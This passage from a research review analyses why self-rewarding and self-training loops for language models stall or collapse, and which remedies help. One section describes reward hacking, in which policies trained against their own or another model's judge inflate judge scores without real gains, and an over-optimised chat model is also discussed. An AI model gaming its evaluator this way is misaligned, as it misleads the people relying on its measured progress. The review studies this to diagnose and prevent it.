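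Wang, He and colleagues report an average consistency of 0.39 for the first round. At that value, their formula gives the reversed order 61% of the weight, so the model should have trained mainly against its own rankings, yet accuracy rose by 1.5 points. Another of their tables gives higher consistency for the early rounds, so the 0.39 may be misreported. If it is right, trusting reliable labels can't explain the gain.

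The penalty makes successive models' judgments more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. In the ordinary loop, successive models agreed on the order of only 39% and then 46% of pairs, compared with 73% and 92% under the penalty. A judge that always favours responses with headings would be perfectly consistent, however, and the penalty wouldn't correct its bias.

If noisy labels are the cause, the judge's errors should cluster on pairs of nearly equal quality, whether people or models wrote the responses. Dropping those pairs should then restore the gains, as suggested by West-of-N's success with pairing the best and worst answers. If the shift between human and model responses is the cause, errors should appear on pairs that differ in style, even when one response is clearly better.

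### Learning the judge's mistakes

Random errors partly average out over a large dataset, but a policy can learn to exploit consistent ones. The standard account of this is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against an imperfect reward model and checked the answers with a larger one that stood in for true preferences. As training went on, the imperfect model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns high scores without doing the task better.

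Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied a self-training loop in which a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted, and restricted its reasoning to keep its accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on the test problems had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy had stayed at about 0.20.

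The pass rate depends on how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy is then

$$\big[a(1-m)+(1-a)f\big]-a=(1-a)f-am\;\le\;1-a$$

The judge's pass rate can't exceed the true rate by much if the policy is usually right. When Zhou let the model reason at length, its accuracy was about 84% before training, so the gap could be at most 0.16 at that accuracy. The observed gap was 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model started at 89%, and the judge's pass rate ended slightly below the true rate.

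Before self-training, the judge passed 72% of answers on GSM8K, though only 21% were right. Two rounds of training widened this gap from 0.51 to 0.74. To find out whether the judge's rewards caused the increase, Zhou repeated the training with rewards for matching the true solution, and the gap barely changed. But accuracy rose by only about 3 points, so even perfect labels helped this policy little. Reward hacking therefore explains the false appearance of progress better than it explains the lack of real progress.

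Using another model as evaluator didn't solve the problem. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge accepted 57% of the policy's wrong answers before the first round and 77% after it. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also became easier to fool. A rising win rate from an outside model such as GPT-4 therefore doesn't prove that a policy isn't exploiting its judge's mistakes, although this evidence comes from grading mathematics, which differs from comparing open-ended answers.

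The judge accepted only about 1% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own solution before comparing it with the policy's. This method works where a problem has one answer that the judge can find itself. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as both policy and judge, hacking inflated scores in three of five runs, so it was not inevitable.

No human-written answers enter this loop. If reward hacking is the cause, the judge's grades for the policy's latest answers should increasingly diverge from people's judgments, or from the truth. If the human-model shift is the cause, the judge can remain reliable on those answers and fail only on human-written ones. Meta-Rewarding's rising grades don't show which happened there, because they came from a more lenient judge.

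### Convergence without a fault

A loop's gains can shrink even without label errors or reward hacking, because repeating a procedure often brings a model close to where that procedure leads. Ferbach and colleagues' selection theory showed this for a fixed reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a loop in which the reward changes along with the model.

In their loop, the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model, $r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. Training makes $\beta$ times the log-ratio of new to old probabilities match this reward, up to a constant for each prompt. An exact round therefore gives

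$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. Suppose a model starts with three possible answers to a prompt:

| Round | Favourite | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
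| 4 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 0.00% |

The favourite answer gains 15.8, 20.8, 11.7 and then 1.7 points. The gains shrink because the other answers have almost no probability left to lose. If the favourite is wrong, the model converges on that wrong answer just as quickly.

The main theorem concerns how often the model remains unsure after $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each. Let $y_T^*(x)$ be the final model's most likely answer to prompt $x$, and let $\delta$ be some small probability. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it holds with high probability that

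$$P_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{S+I_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt n}, \qquad S=c^{-1/2}, \qquad I_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $\kappa_0$ measures how uncertain the starting model is. It is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any round's model gives its most likely answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The proof assumes that $c$ and $\gamma$ are above zero, that the model can represent each round's ideal solution exactly, and that $\beta$ is at most about $1/\sqrt n$.

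The starting model affects only $I_T$, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n=10{,}000$, $c=0.01$ and $\kappa_0=100$, the sum $S+I_T$ is 20.0 after one round, then 13.0, 10.9 and 10.3, while $S$ stays at 10. Each improvement in the bound is less than a third of the one before. Only more data per round lowers $S$, and halving it takes about four times as many pairs. Fu and colleagues point out that published self-rewarding results also improve quickly at first and then level off.

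The result is weaker than it looks because the bound can at most halve, however many rounds follow. This limit holds because $c$ is a minimum that includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$ and $I_T$ cannot exceed $S$.

It is also of little use for long answers. If a model gives each token of its most likely 400-token answer a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about $5\times10^{-19}$. With 5,000 pairs per round, $1+\sqrt{nc}$ is then almost exactly 1, and $I_T$ hardly decays. Meta-Rewarding's answers are roughly this long, at about 2,000 characters. Its win rates don't follow the predicted curve either, since the fourth round added more than the first.

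The theorem is about confidence, not correctness or human preference. Convergence would make successive policies increasingly alike, even with a perfect judge. But it would not explain why the judge's agreement with people fell after Meta-Rewarding's second round.

### Nothing new to learn

A model can improve from its own judgments only if it judges responses better than it writes them. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the difference between these abilities the generation-verification gap and argue that it largely governs self-improvement. In their experiments, one version of the gap grew steadily with the computing power used to pretrain the model, so larger models should have more to gain.

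*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap in a way that is easy to measure, as the accuracy of the model's choice from several candidates minus the accuracy of a single answer. Majority voting is one way to choose. On three of the paper's test sets, the most common of 32 answers was right more often than a single answer, which gives the model something to train on.

Training on the majority answer closes the gap in accuracy between a single answer and a majority vote. Suppose a model answers questions with two possible answers, and is right 60% of the time on three-quarters of them and 40% of the time on the rest. A single answer is right 55% of the time, and the majority of five is right 59% of the time. If training continues until the model always gives the answer it originally favoured, accuracy reaches 75% and stops there, because every vote is unanimous and the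 majority is no more accurate than a single answer.

The model got worse on the last quarter of the questions. At the start, five attempts would have included at least one right answer on 97% of all questions. By the end, that figure had fallen to 75%, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time on the last quarter. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports a milder version of this in real models. The share of problems solved within a few attempts rose during self-improvement, while the share solved within many attempts fell slightly.

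Sharpening means concentrating probability on answers that a model already favours. Fu and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Huang and others (not the Huang who ran the reward-model experiments) with proposing it as a driver of self-improvement, though that paper analysed only a single round. Fu and colleagues' theorem extends the idea to many rounds.

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) tested whether repeated training adds new abilities. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming. They checked each model's own answers against known solutions, so the training did not rely on a noisy judge. They tried fine-tuning on correct answers, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and alternating between the two. Accuracy generally rose at first, then levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds.

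They then took the problems that Mistral 7B failed after its first round of training but solved after a later one. When they gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each, it solved nearly all of them. Later rounds had mostly taught the model to choose answers it could already produce. The evidence for this is weak on the common-sense questions, which are multiple choice, because 64 varied guesses would usually include the right option. It is stronger on mathematics, where a lucky guess is much less likely.

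Over the same rounds, the sampled solutions, both right and wrong, became less diverse in wording, meaning and equations. Wu, Li and Liu call this combination of rising accuracy and declining broader ability "self-improvement reversal".

Performance on unfamiliar problems also suffered. When Mistral was trained on GSM8K and tested on algebra problems at five levels of difficulty, overall accuracy fell with fine-tuning and with the alternating method. It rose with DPO, but the gains came from easier problems. The relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened under all three methods.

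That decline also comes from a distribution shift, but the shift is between kinds of problem, not between model-written and human-written answers. Researchers could test whether limited information is the cause by comparing accuracy on one attempt with success over many. If single-attempt accuracy rises while success over many attempts doesn't, the loop is sharpening. Adding outside information, such as true solutions, should then restart the gains, as it did in the logic-puzzle experiment described earlier. Collecting more answers from the same source should not restart them, which also fits the early saturation in Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic data.

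### Damage through shared weights

In a self-rewarding loop, every update to the policy also changes the judge. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, identify this link as a reason that some loops collapse. They track what they call self-reward fidelity:

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[1-|o(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y)|\big]$$

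Here $r_\theta$ is the model's own score for an answer and $o$ is a trusted evaluator's score, both between 0 and 1. When both scores are yes-or-no verdicts, $F$ is the share of the policy's latest answers on which they agree.

GPT-5 served as the trusted evaluator. In tests on answering safely, Llama 3.1 8B began with a fidelity of 84.8%, and GPT-5 approved 89.9% of its answers. Its approval rate was 92.2% after three ordinary self-rewarding rounds. Llama 3.2 3B began with a fidelity of only 71.8%, and its approval rate fell from 88.6% to 45.4% without any interference. With CREAM's consistency penalty, the rate still fell to 56.4%.

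To test whether poor labels cause such collapses, the team flipped some of the 8-billion-parameter model's correct verdicts. When this lowered initial fidelity to 80.6%, three rounds raised approval by 0.3 points. At 72.1%, approval fell by 13.3 points. Correcting wrong verdicts instead raised it as high as 95.6%. The initial fidelity needed for improvement differs between models, and the smaller one needed some of its labels corrected before it improved.

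They then separated the direct harm of bad labels from the harm that builds up through the judge. They put two copies of the model through an identical first round with flipped labels, and they flipped no labels after that. One copy continued with its updated judge, and the other returned to the original judge for the remaining rounds.

| Initial fidelity | Change in approval, first round | Further change, updated judge | Further change, original judge |
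|---|---|---|---|
| 72.1% | −0.5 points | −12.8 points | −0.1 points |
| 17.0% | −29.5 points | −48.8 points | −6.0 points |

Much as the noise formula predicts, the first round did little damage when most labels were right and pushed the policy in the wrong direction when most were wrong. At 72.1%, almost all of the later loss came from letting the judge change.

Zhu and colleagues explain this through the gradients. Let $L_J$ be a loss that falls as the judge improves, and let $g$ be the gradient from training on answers. After one small step of size $\eta$,

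$$L_J(\theta-\eta g)\approx L_J(\theta)-\eta\,\langle\nabla L_J(\theta),\,g\rangle$$

If the inner product is positive, learning to answer also improves the judging. If bad labels turn it negative, the same step makes the judge worse, and the next round's labels become less accurate. The proof covers only a single step, so it doesn't show that a loop must collapse.

They also weakened the parts of each update that would most change the judge's verdicts on 16 fixed examples. Llama 3.2 3B then finished at 84.4% instead of 45.4%. But when training goes well, keeping the original judge throughout limits fidelity. With Llama 3.1 8B, fidelity rose to 91.1% when the judge could change and stayed at 84.8% when it couldn't, although approval differed by less than a point.

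These experiments show that training on answers can damage a judge without any change from model-written to human-written text. That fits the timing of Meta-Rewarding's decline, which came in the rounds without direct judge training, but the match isn't close. In Zhu and colleagues' failing runs, the answers got worse along with the judge, whereas Meta-Rewarding's policy kept improving in GPT-4's ratings. Zhu and colleagues also used another model as the evaluator, and most of their detailed tests concern safety verdicts.

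### Predictions that tell the causes apart

The most useful missing measurement is the judge's agreement with people on the policy's latest answers in each round, alongside its agreement with them on a fixed set of human-written answers. This need not require many labels. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, estimates of fidelity from samples of 256 labelled answers varied by only one or two points. The table assumes that a loop has just one of these problems, but several could occur together.

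| Cause | Judge's agreement with people on the policy's latest answers | Judge's agreement with people on human-written answers | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-model shift | Holds or rises | Falls, mainly where the two answers differ in style | Training the judge on human-written pairs restores its agreement there |
| Pairs too alike | Holds, perhaps with more ties | Little change | Pairing new answers with older ones restarts the policy's gains under the same judge |
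| Noisy labels | Low on answers of nearly equal quality | Low on answers of nearly equal quality | Dropping or softening close verdicts restores the gains |
| Reward hacking | Falls while the judge's scores rise | Need not change | Rewarding verified answers stops the rise in scores without matching quality |
| Ordinary convergence | Holds | Levels off | Successive policies become nearly identical even with perfect labels |
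| Limited new information | Levels off | Levels off | Success on one attempt rises, but success over many attempts does not |
| Damage through shared weights | Falls | Falls | Keeping the original judge stops the decline |

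## What keeps self-training in line with human preferences?

The most direct remedy is to keep asking people which of the model's latest answers they prefer. Companies that do this have also used people to check the results. Cheaper remedies change where the paired answers come from, make a model's own judges agree, or mix human and synthetic data. Several of these raised win rates, as graded by other models. No study of these cheaper remedies tested whether a judge's agreement with people on human-written answers stopped falling.

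### New human labels on the latest answers

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta built its Llama 2 chat models this way. Annotators wrote prompts, chose between two answers from different versions of the model, and recorded how much better the chosen answer was. Meta trained reward models on each week's new comparisons along with the earlier ones, used the reward models to improve the policy, then had annotators compare the improved policy's answers. It produced five versions of the policy and collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

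Meta said each new policy needed new labels because of distribution shift. A reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when the answers it scores are unlike those in its training data, which happens as the policy changes. The shift proposed for Meta-Rewarding is in the opposite direction.

Meta's reward model for helpfulness correctly ranked 80.0% of SHP's pairs of human-written Reddit comments. Its training data combined Meta's own comparisons with public datasets, including SHP, and Meta saw no harm from keeping those datasets in. A reward model can therefore train heavily on model-written answers and still rank human-written ones well, at least when it also trains on some of them. Fresh human labels evidently don't make near-equal answers easy to rank. On Meta's own held-out comparisons, the same model was right 80.7% of the time when annotators had marked one answer as significantly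 better, but only 54.7% when the difference was negligible.

Meta also found that it had to keep old answers. Up to the third version, the policy trained only on the best answers from the previous version, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta reports that adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this, but gives no figures. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) describes a similar precaution, in which each round reuses up to 30% of the previous round's pairs and 15% of those from the round before that. A teacher model rates five of the policy's answers alongside a reference answer, so the loop adds no new human labels.

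*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a recent recipe that still relies on people. It produced 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, trained annotators rank answers to recent conversations and rewrite some of the poor ones. The team trains new reward models on the rankings, then trains a new policy against them. It also removes pairs whose answers differ too much in length or number of emojis, and tracks whether such features are more common among the chosen answers. The shift explanation assumes a judge that learns to reward a style, and these checks address that problem.

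People compared the versions before the public launch. The third version won 37.4% of comparisons with GPT-4o and the seventh won 46.2%. Each new version won between 50.2% and 52.5% of comparisons with its immediate predecessor when people judged, but between 53.6% and 57.6% when the reward models judged, so the reward models overestimated the progress even with fresh labels.

After the launch, the twelfth version was optimised too hard against its reward model. Its win rate under the reward model was 70.7% on conversations from users, but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers. In a randomised test with real users, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. Seven of the eight models released after the launch increased engagement, but people may keep using a product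 for reasons other than the quality of its answers.

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its model of that name, also used human evaluation. Annotators compared the model's answers with GPT-4o's before and after a final "polishing" stage aimed at human preferences, and the model did substantially better after polishing. The comparison covers the whole stage, so it doesn't isolate the effect of new labels.

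Other teams try to use fewer human labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators verify preferences with external tools and strong language models, and these labels guide a model that labels many more pairs. The team adds new human labels as the process repeats. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) uses no new human labels. In each round, it retrains the reward model on comparisons between the updated policy's answers and the previous policy's. This keeps the reward model's training data close to what the policy now writes, but no person confirms that the newer answers are better.

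### Users' complaints as rejected answers

Chatbot users often show that an answer was poor by correcting it or asking again. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used these reactions in place of paid labels. They started from 88,920 real conversations with ChatGPT, in which GPT-4 had inferred from the users' messages whether they were satisfied. About 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% showed satisfaction.

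For each complaint, the rejected answer is the reply that the user disliked, and it stays the same in every round. The chosen answer is a fresh sample from the current policy, prompted with the complaint and an instruction to do better. The policy then trains on these pairs with DPO. The method uses no judge to compare the two answers, so judge drift can't occur, but it assumes that the new answer is better. That assumption will sometimes be wrong when the policy is small and the rejected answer came from ChatGPT.

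The team trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Before the first round, they trained each on 491 pairs in which ChatGPT had replaced a reply the user disliked with a satisfactory one. The table shows scores on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Models grade the responses in both benchmarks.

| Test | Original model | After warm start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
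|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench, 7B | 48.7 | 49.1 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| WildBench, 14B | 55.1 | 54.9 | 57.3 | 58.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, 7B | 39.7% | 42.1% | 40.3% | 42.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2, 14B | 43.6% | 45.8% | 47.5% | 44.9% |

WildBench scores rose in both rounds. On AlpacaEval 2, nearly all of the improvement came from the warm start, and after two rounds both models were within a point of their warm-start scores. In a longer run with the smaller model, the WildBench score reached 52.5 in round 4 and fell to 51.2 in round 5, while two rival methods peaked in the first round and then declined.

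Much of the benefit seems to come from using a fixed rejected answer from outside the policy, whether or not a user disliked it. Wang, Li and colleagues also ran the method on *UltraFeedback*, where the rejected answers are other models' lower-scoring ones. The best WildBench gain was 2.3 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger, compared with 3.0 and 3.3 with answers that real users had complained about.

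They also prove that the training signal doesn't vanish. But the proof assumes that a fixed share of pairs always remains unlearned and that the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs have different gradients, which is most of the conclusion. Another reason for caution about this kind of data is that Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering and relied mainly on trained annotators.

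### Human-written answers as a target

One way to keep a model's answers from drifting away from human-written ones is to train the model to write more like people. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, a method that does this without a judge. SPIN takes a dataset of prompts with good answers, has the current model answer the same prompts, and always marks the dataset's answer as chosen and the model's as rejected. The updated model writes the rejected answers for the next round.

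The loss is the same as in DPO, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\lambda\,[\,h_\theta(y)-h_\theta(y')\,]\big)\Big],\qquad y\sim p_{\text{data}},\quad y'\sim\pi_t$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the dataset's answers, $\pi_t$ is the current model, and $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio of the new model's probability to the current model's. Training lowers the loss by making the dataset's answers more likely and the current model's answers less likely.

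The method's limit follows from this loss. Suppose the model already writes exactly as the dataset does, so that $\pi_t=p_{\text{data}}$. Then $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so $h_\theta$ has the same average over both, and the average gap inside the brackets is zero whatever the new weights are. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, its average can't be lower than its value at zero, which is $\log 2$. As in DPO, the loss is already $\log 2$ before any training, so no update can lower it.

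Chen, Deng and colleagues also worked out how a model approaches this point. If each round reaches the exact minimum of the loss, the next model is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Dividing both sides by $p_{\text{data}}$ shows that each round raises the ratio $\pi_t/p_{\text{data}}$ to the power $1-1/\lambda$, up to a constant factor. Suppose $\lambda=2$ and, for some prompt, people write a list and a paragraph equally often, while the model writes the list 16 times as often. This ratio falls from 16 to 4 after one round, 2 after two and about 1.4 after three. The steps shrink as the model gets closer to the dataset. With $\lambda$ below one half, exact updates would overshoot by more each round, though real training usually stops short of the exact minimum.

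They trained a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral and averaged its scores on six benchmarks with known answers. The average rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and the last two added about one point combined. They acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits how well the model can perform.

The target responses that set the ceiling in this experiment came from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues that OpenAI's models produced, although Chen, Deng and colleagues describe the target as human data. Their results show that a model can approach a fixed set of answers, but not that imitating human writing preserves agreement with human preferences. The training loop also had no judge whose agreement with those preferences they could track.

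A fixed target is a problem when the model is already better than the dataset, because the same loss then trains the model toward worse responses. This may be what happened when Wang, Li and colleagues ran SPIN for comparison. After two rounds with replies that had satisfied ChatGPT's users, the smaller Qwen model's WildBench score fell from 48.7 to 37.9. With answers from *UltraFeedback*, it fell to 25.9.

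### Older model answers as rejected ones

A self-rewarding loop can also take its rejected answers from an older version of the same model. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* proposes this to keep the chosen and rejected answers from becoming too similar. In an ordinary self-rewarding loop with Llama 3.1 8B, the worst answers improved along with the best ones, and the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, shrank by a factor of nine over four rounds.

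In the modified loop, the current model and the initial fine-tuned model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model grades all fourteen. The current model's best answer is the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring answer from either model is the rejected one.

A second step is meant to improve the chosen answer. The team trains a temporary "future" model on these pairs and has it write seven more answers. The best of these replaces the chosen answer if it is better, and the current model then trains on the updated pairs. Each round involves training twice, so the team compared two rounds of this method with four ordinary rounds. The table shows each method's best round on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the grader.

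| Method, Llama 3.1 8B | Best round | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial fine-tuned model | – | 5.96% | 8.73% |
| SPIN | 4 | 6.83% | 8.93% |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 4 | 19.69% | 19.92% |
| Older rejected answers only | 4 | 29.06% | 25.73% |
| Older rejected answers and future model | 2 | 29.44% | 27.94% |

The full method beat ordinary self-rewarding by nearly ten points in win rate and by eight after length control. Most of the gain came from the older rejected answers, and the future model added only two points to the length-controlled rate. The gain after length control varied between models, at about 12 points for Qwen2.5 7B but only 3 for Llama 3.1 70B.

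The team also replaced the model's own judging with a fixed outside judge, AutoJ, and the modified loop still outperformed the ordinary one. We would expect this if weak contrast, rather than the human-model shift, limits progress.

Roe and colleagues' DPO runs showed that pairing new answers with old ones can reinforce any difference between the models that wrote them, including habits that no one values. Here the current model's grades offer some protection, because they decide which of the seven new answers to use. The team neither asked people to rate the answers nor tested the judge on human-labelled data, so the higher win rates don't show whether the policy stayed closer to human preferences.

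### Making a model's judges agree

Other remedies try to make the labels more reliable without changing the answers. CREAM's consistency penalty compares successive models' rankings, and the fragility study protected the judge from harmful updates. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges inside the same model, one that writes a verdict under a grading prompt and the implicit reward that DPO creates. In an ordinary self-rewarding loop with Mistral 7B, the two disagreed on about half of all pairs in every round.

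That is as bad as it sounds. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two judges' accuracies, and suppose that they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$ab+(1-a)(1-b)=\tfrac12+2\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\left(b-\tfrac12\right)$$

Agreement on only half of the pairs therefore means that at least one judge does no better than chance. The weaker judge was probably the written verdicts, which were right only about 50% of the time on RewardBench, where the implicit reward did better.

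The proposed method, self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR), adds a loss that pulls each judge's stated probability towards the other's whenever the other is at least 70% confident. It then applies DPO only to the pairs on which both judges currently agree. The judges reassess each pair as training proceeds, so the labels are never stored.

Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds with Mistral 7B, and GPT-4 graded the answers. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

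| Source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdicts (ordinary self-rewarding) | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Separate reward model | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| SCIR | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% |

SCIR's gains grew from round to round, though the average answer also doubled in length. The separate reward model, trained on other models' answers, performed worse, and Zhou and colleagues suggest distribution shift as a possible reason. In the third round, removing the consistency loss lowered the final win rate to 22.7%, and removing the agreement filter lowered it to 22.4%, so neither part alone accounts for most of the gain.

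Filtering by agreement works because two judges rarely make the same mistake if their errors are independent. If each is right 70% of the time, they agree on 58% of pairs and are right about

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}\approx 84\%$$

of those. If they share all their mistakes, they agree on every pair and are still right only 70% of the time. The consistency loss pushes the judges towards the second case and, like CREAM's penalty, can't correct a bias that they share.

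Results on RewardBench are somewhat reassuring on this point. With an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, SCIR's agreed verdicts became more accurate with each round, while the ordinary loop's became less accurate. This is closer to a test of transfer than a win rate is, because the labels don't come from the model. But models wrote most of RewardBench's answers, and each method was scored only on the pairs where it gave a usable verdict, so the methods were scored on different sets of pairs.

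### Mixing human and synthetic data

Adding human data to the loop seems a natural way to keep self-training in line with human preferences. West-of-N trained its reward model on equal numbers of human-labelled and self-labelled pairs, and in collapse theory a share of real data keeps human-typical answers from disappearing. Banerjee and colleagues asked which data a developer should buy with a fixed budget.

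A human comparison cost an estimated $1.30, based on what Anthropic had paid crowdworkers. A synthetic pair cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries, so $100 bought 76 human comparisons or nearly 10,000 synthetic pairs on helpfulness. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote both answers in each synthetic pair, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model labelled the pair by a majority of 32 votes.

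The team trained Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at budgets from $100 to $1,000, plus a $13,000 budget for human data. It trained each model to imitate the chosen answers and then applied DPO, without repeating the process. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts.

Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and adding more data sometimes made results worse. At the $1,000 budget, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. All the synthetic pairs came from one generator and one judge, so later pairs probably repeated much of the information in earlier ones.

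Human data followed the opposite pattern. With up to $1,000 of HelpSteer3 comparisons, the models stayed close to their untrained baselines on helpfulness. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 comparisons, human data beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data never caught up with synthetic data. Qwen's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human-labelled examples and took about 6,000 to recover. Ten thousand comparisons is small by industry standards. At $1.30 each, the comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 would have cost about $1.8 million.

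Averaged over two runs, almost every mixture of human and synthetic data did worse than the better of the two sources alone. Banerjee and colleagues divided $13,000 between the sources, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that, on the helpfulness task, spending 95% on human data still gave almost seven synthetic pairs for every human one, and spending 99% gave about 1.3. For Llama on summaries, the mixtures won between 52% and 56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

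A shortage of synthetic data can't easily explain this, since even 5% of the budget, $650, is more than synthetic data needed to reach its plateau. The human data seems to have moved the models away from what they learned from the synthetic data. West-of-N's equal mixture did help, but it was used to train a reward model and included the policy's own answers. Banerjee and colleagues also combined both kinds of data in a single run, and leave open whether a small amount of carefully chosen human data would work better.

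The choice of human data also mattered. Training on SHP's forum comments did worse than no training at all, even after the team tried to clean the data by keeping four question-and-answer forums, taking one pair per post, and requiring the preferred comment to have more than twice the other's score. Models trained on SHP also wrote answers of very uneven length. Anthropic's HH data did better than SHP but worse than HelpSteer3, even though the test prompts came from HH. Using human-written text is therefore not enough to keep self-training in line with human preferences.

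These comparisons all use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the team updated only a small set of added weights. The results also depend on a model's grades. On 50 comparisons per task, the grader agreed with two human annotators 72% and 76% of the time on helpfulness, and 78% and 66% of the time on summaries. The annotators agreed with each other about as often, but both were researchers on the study, and the sample is small. The team trained each model only once, so the study doesn't test whether adding human data in every round would stop a judge from drifting.
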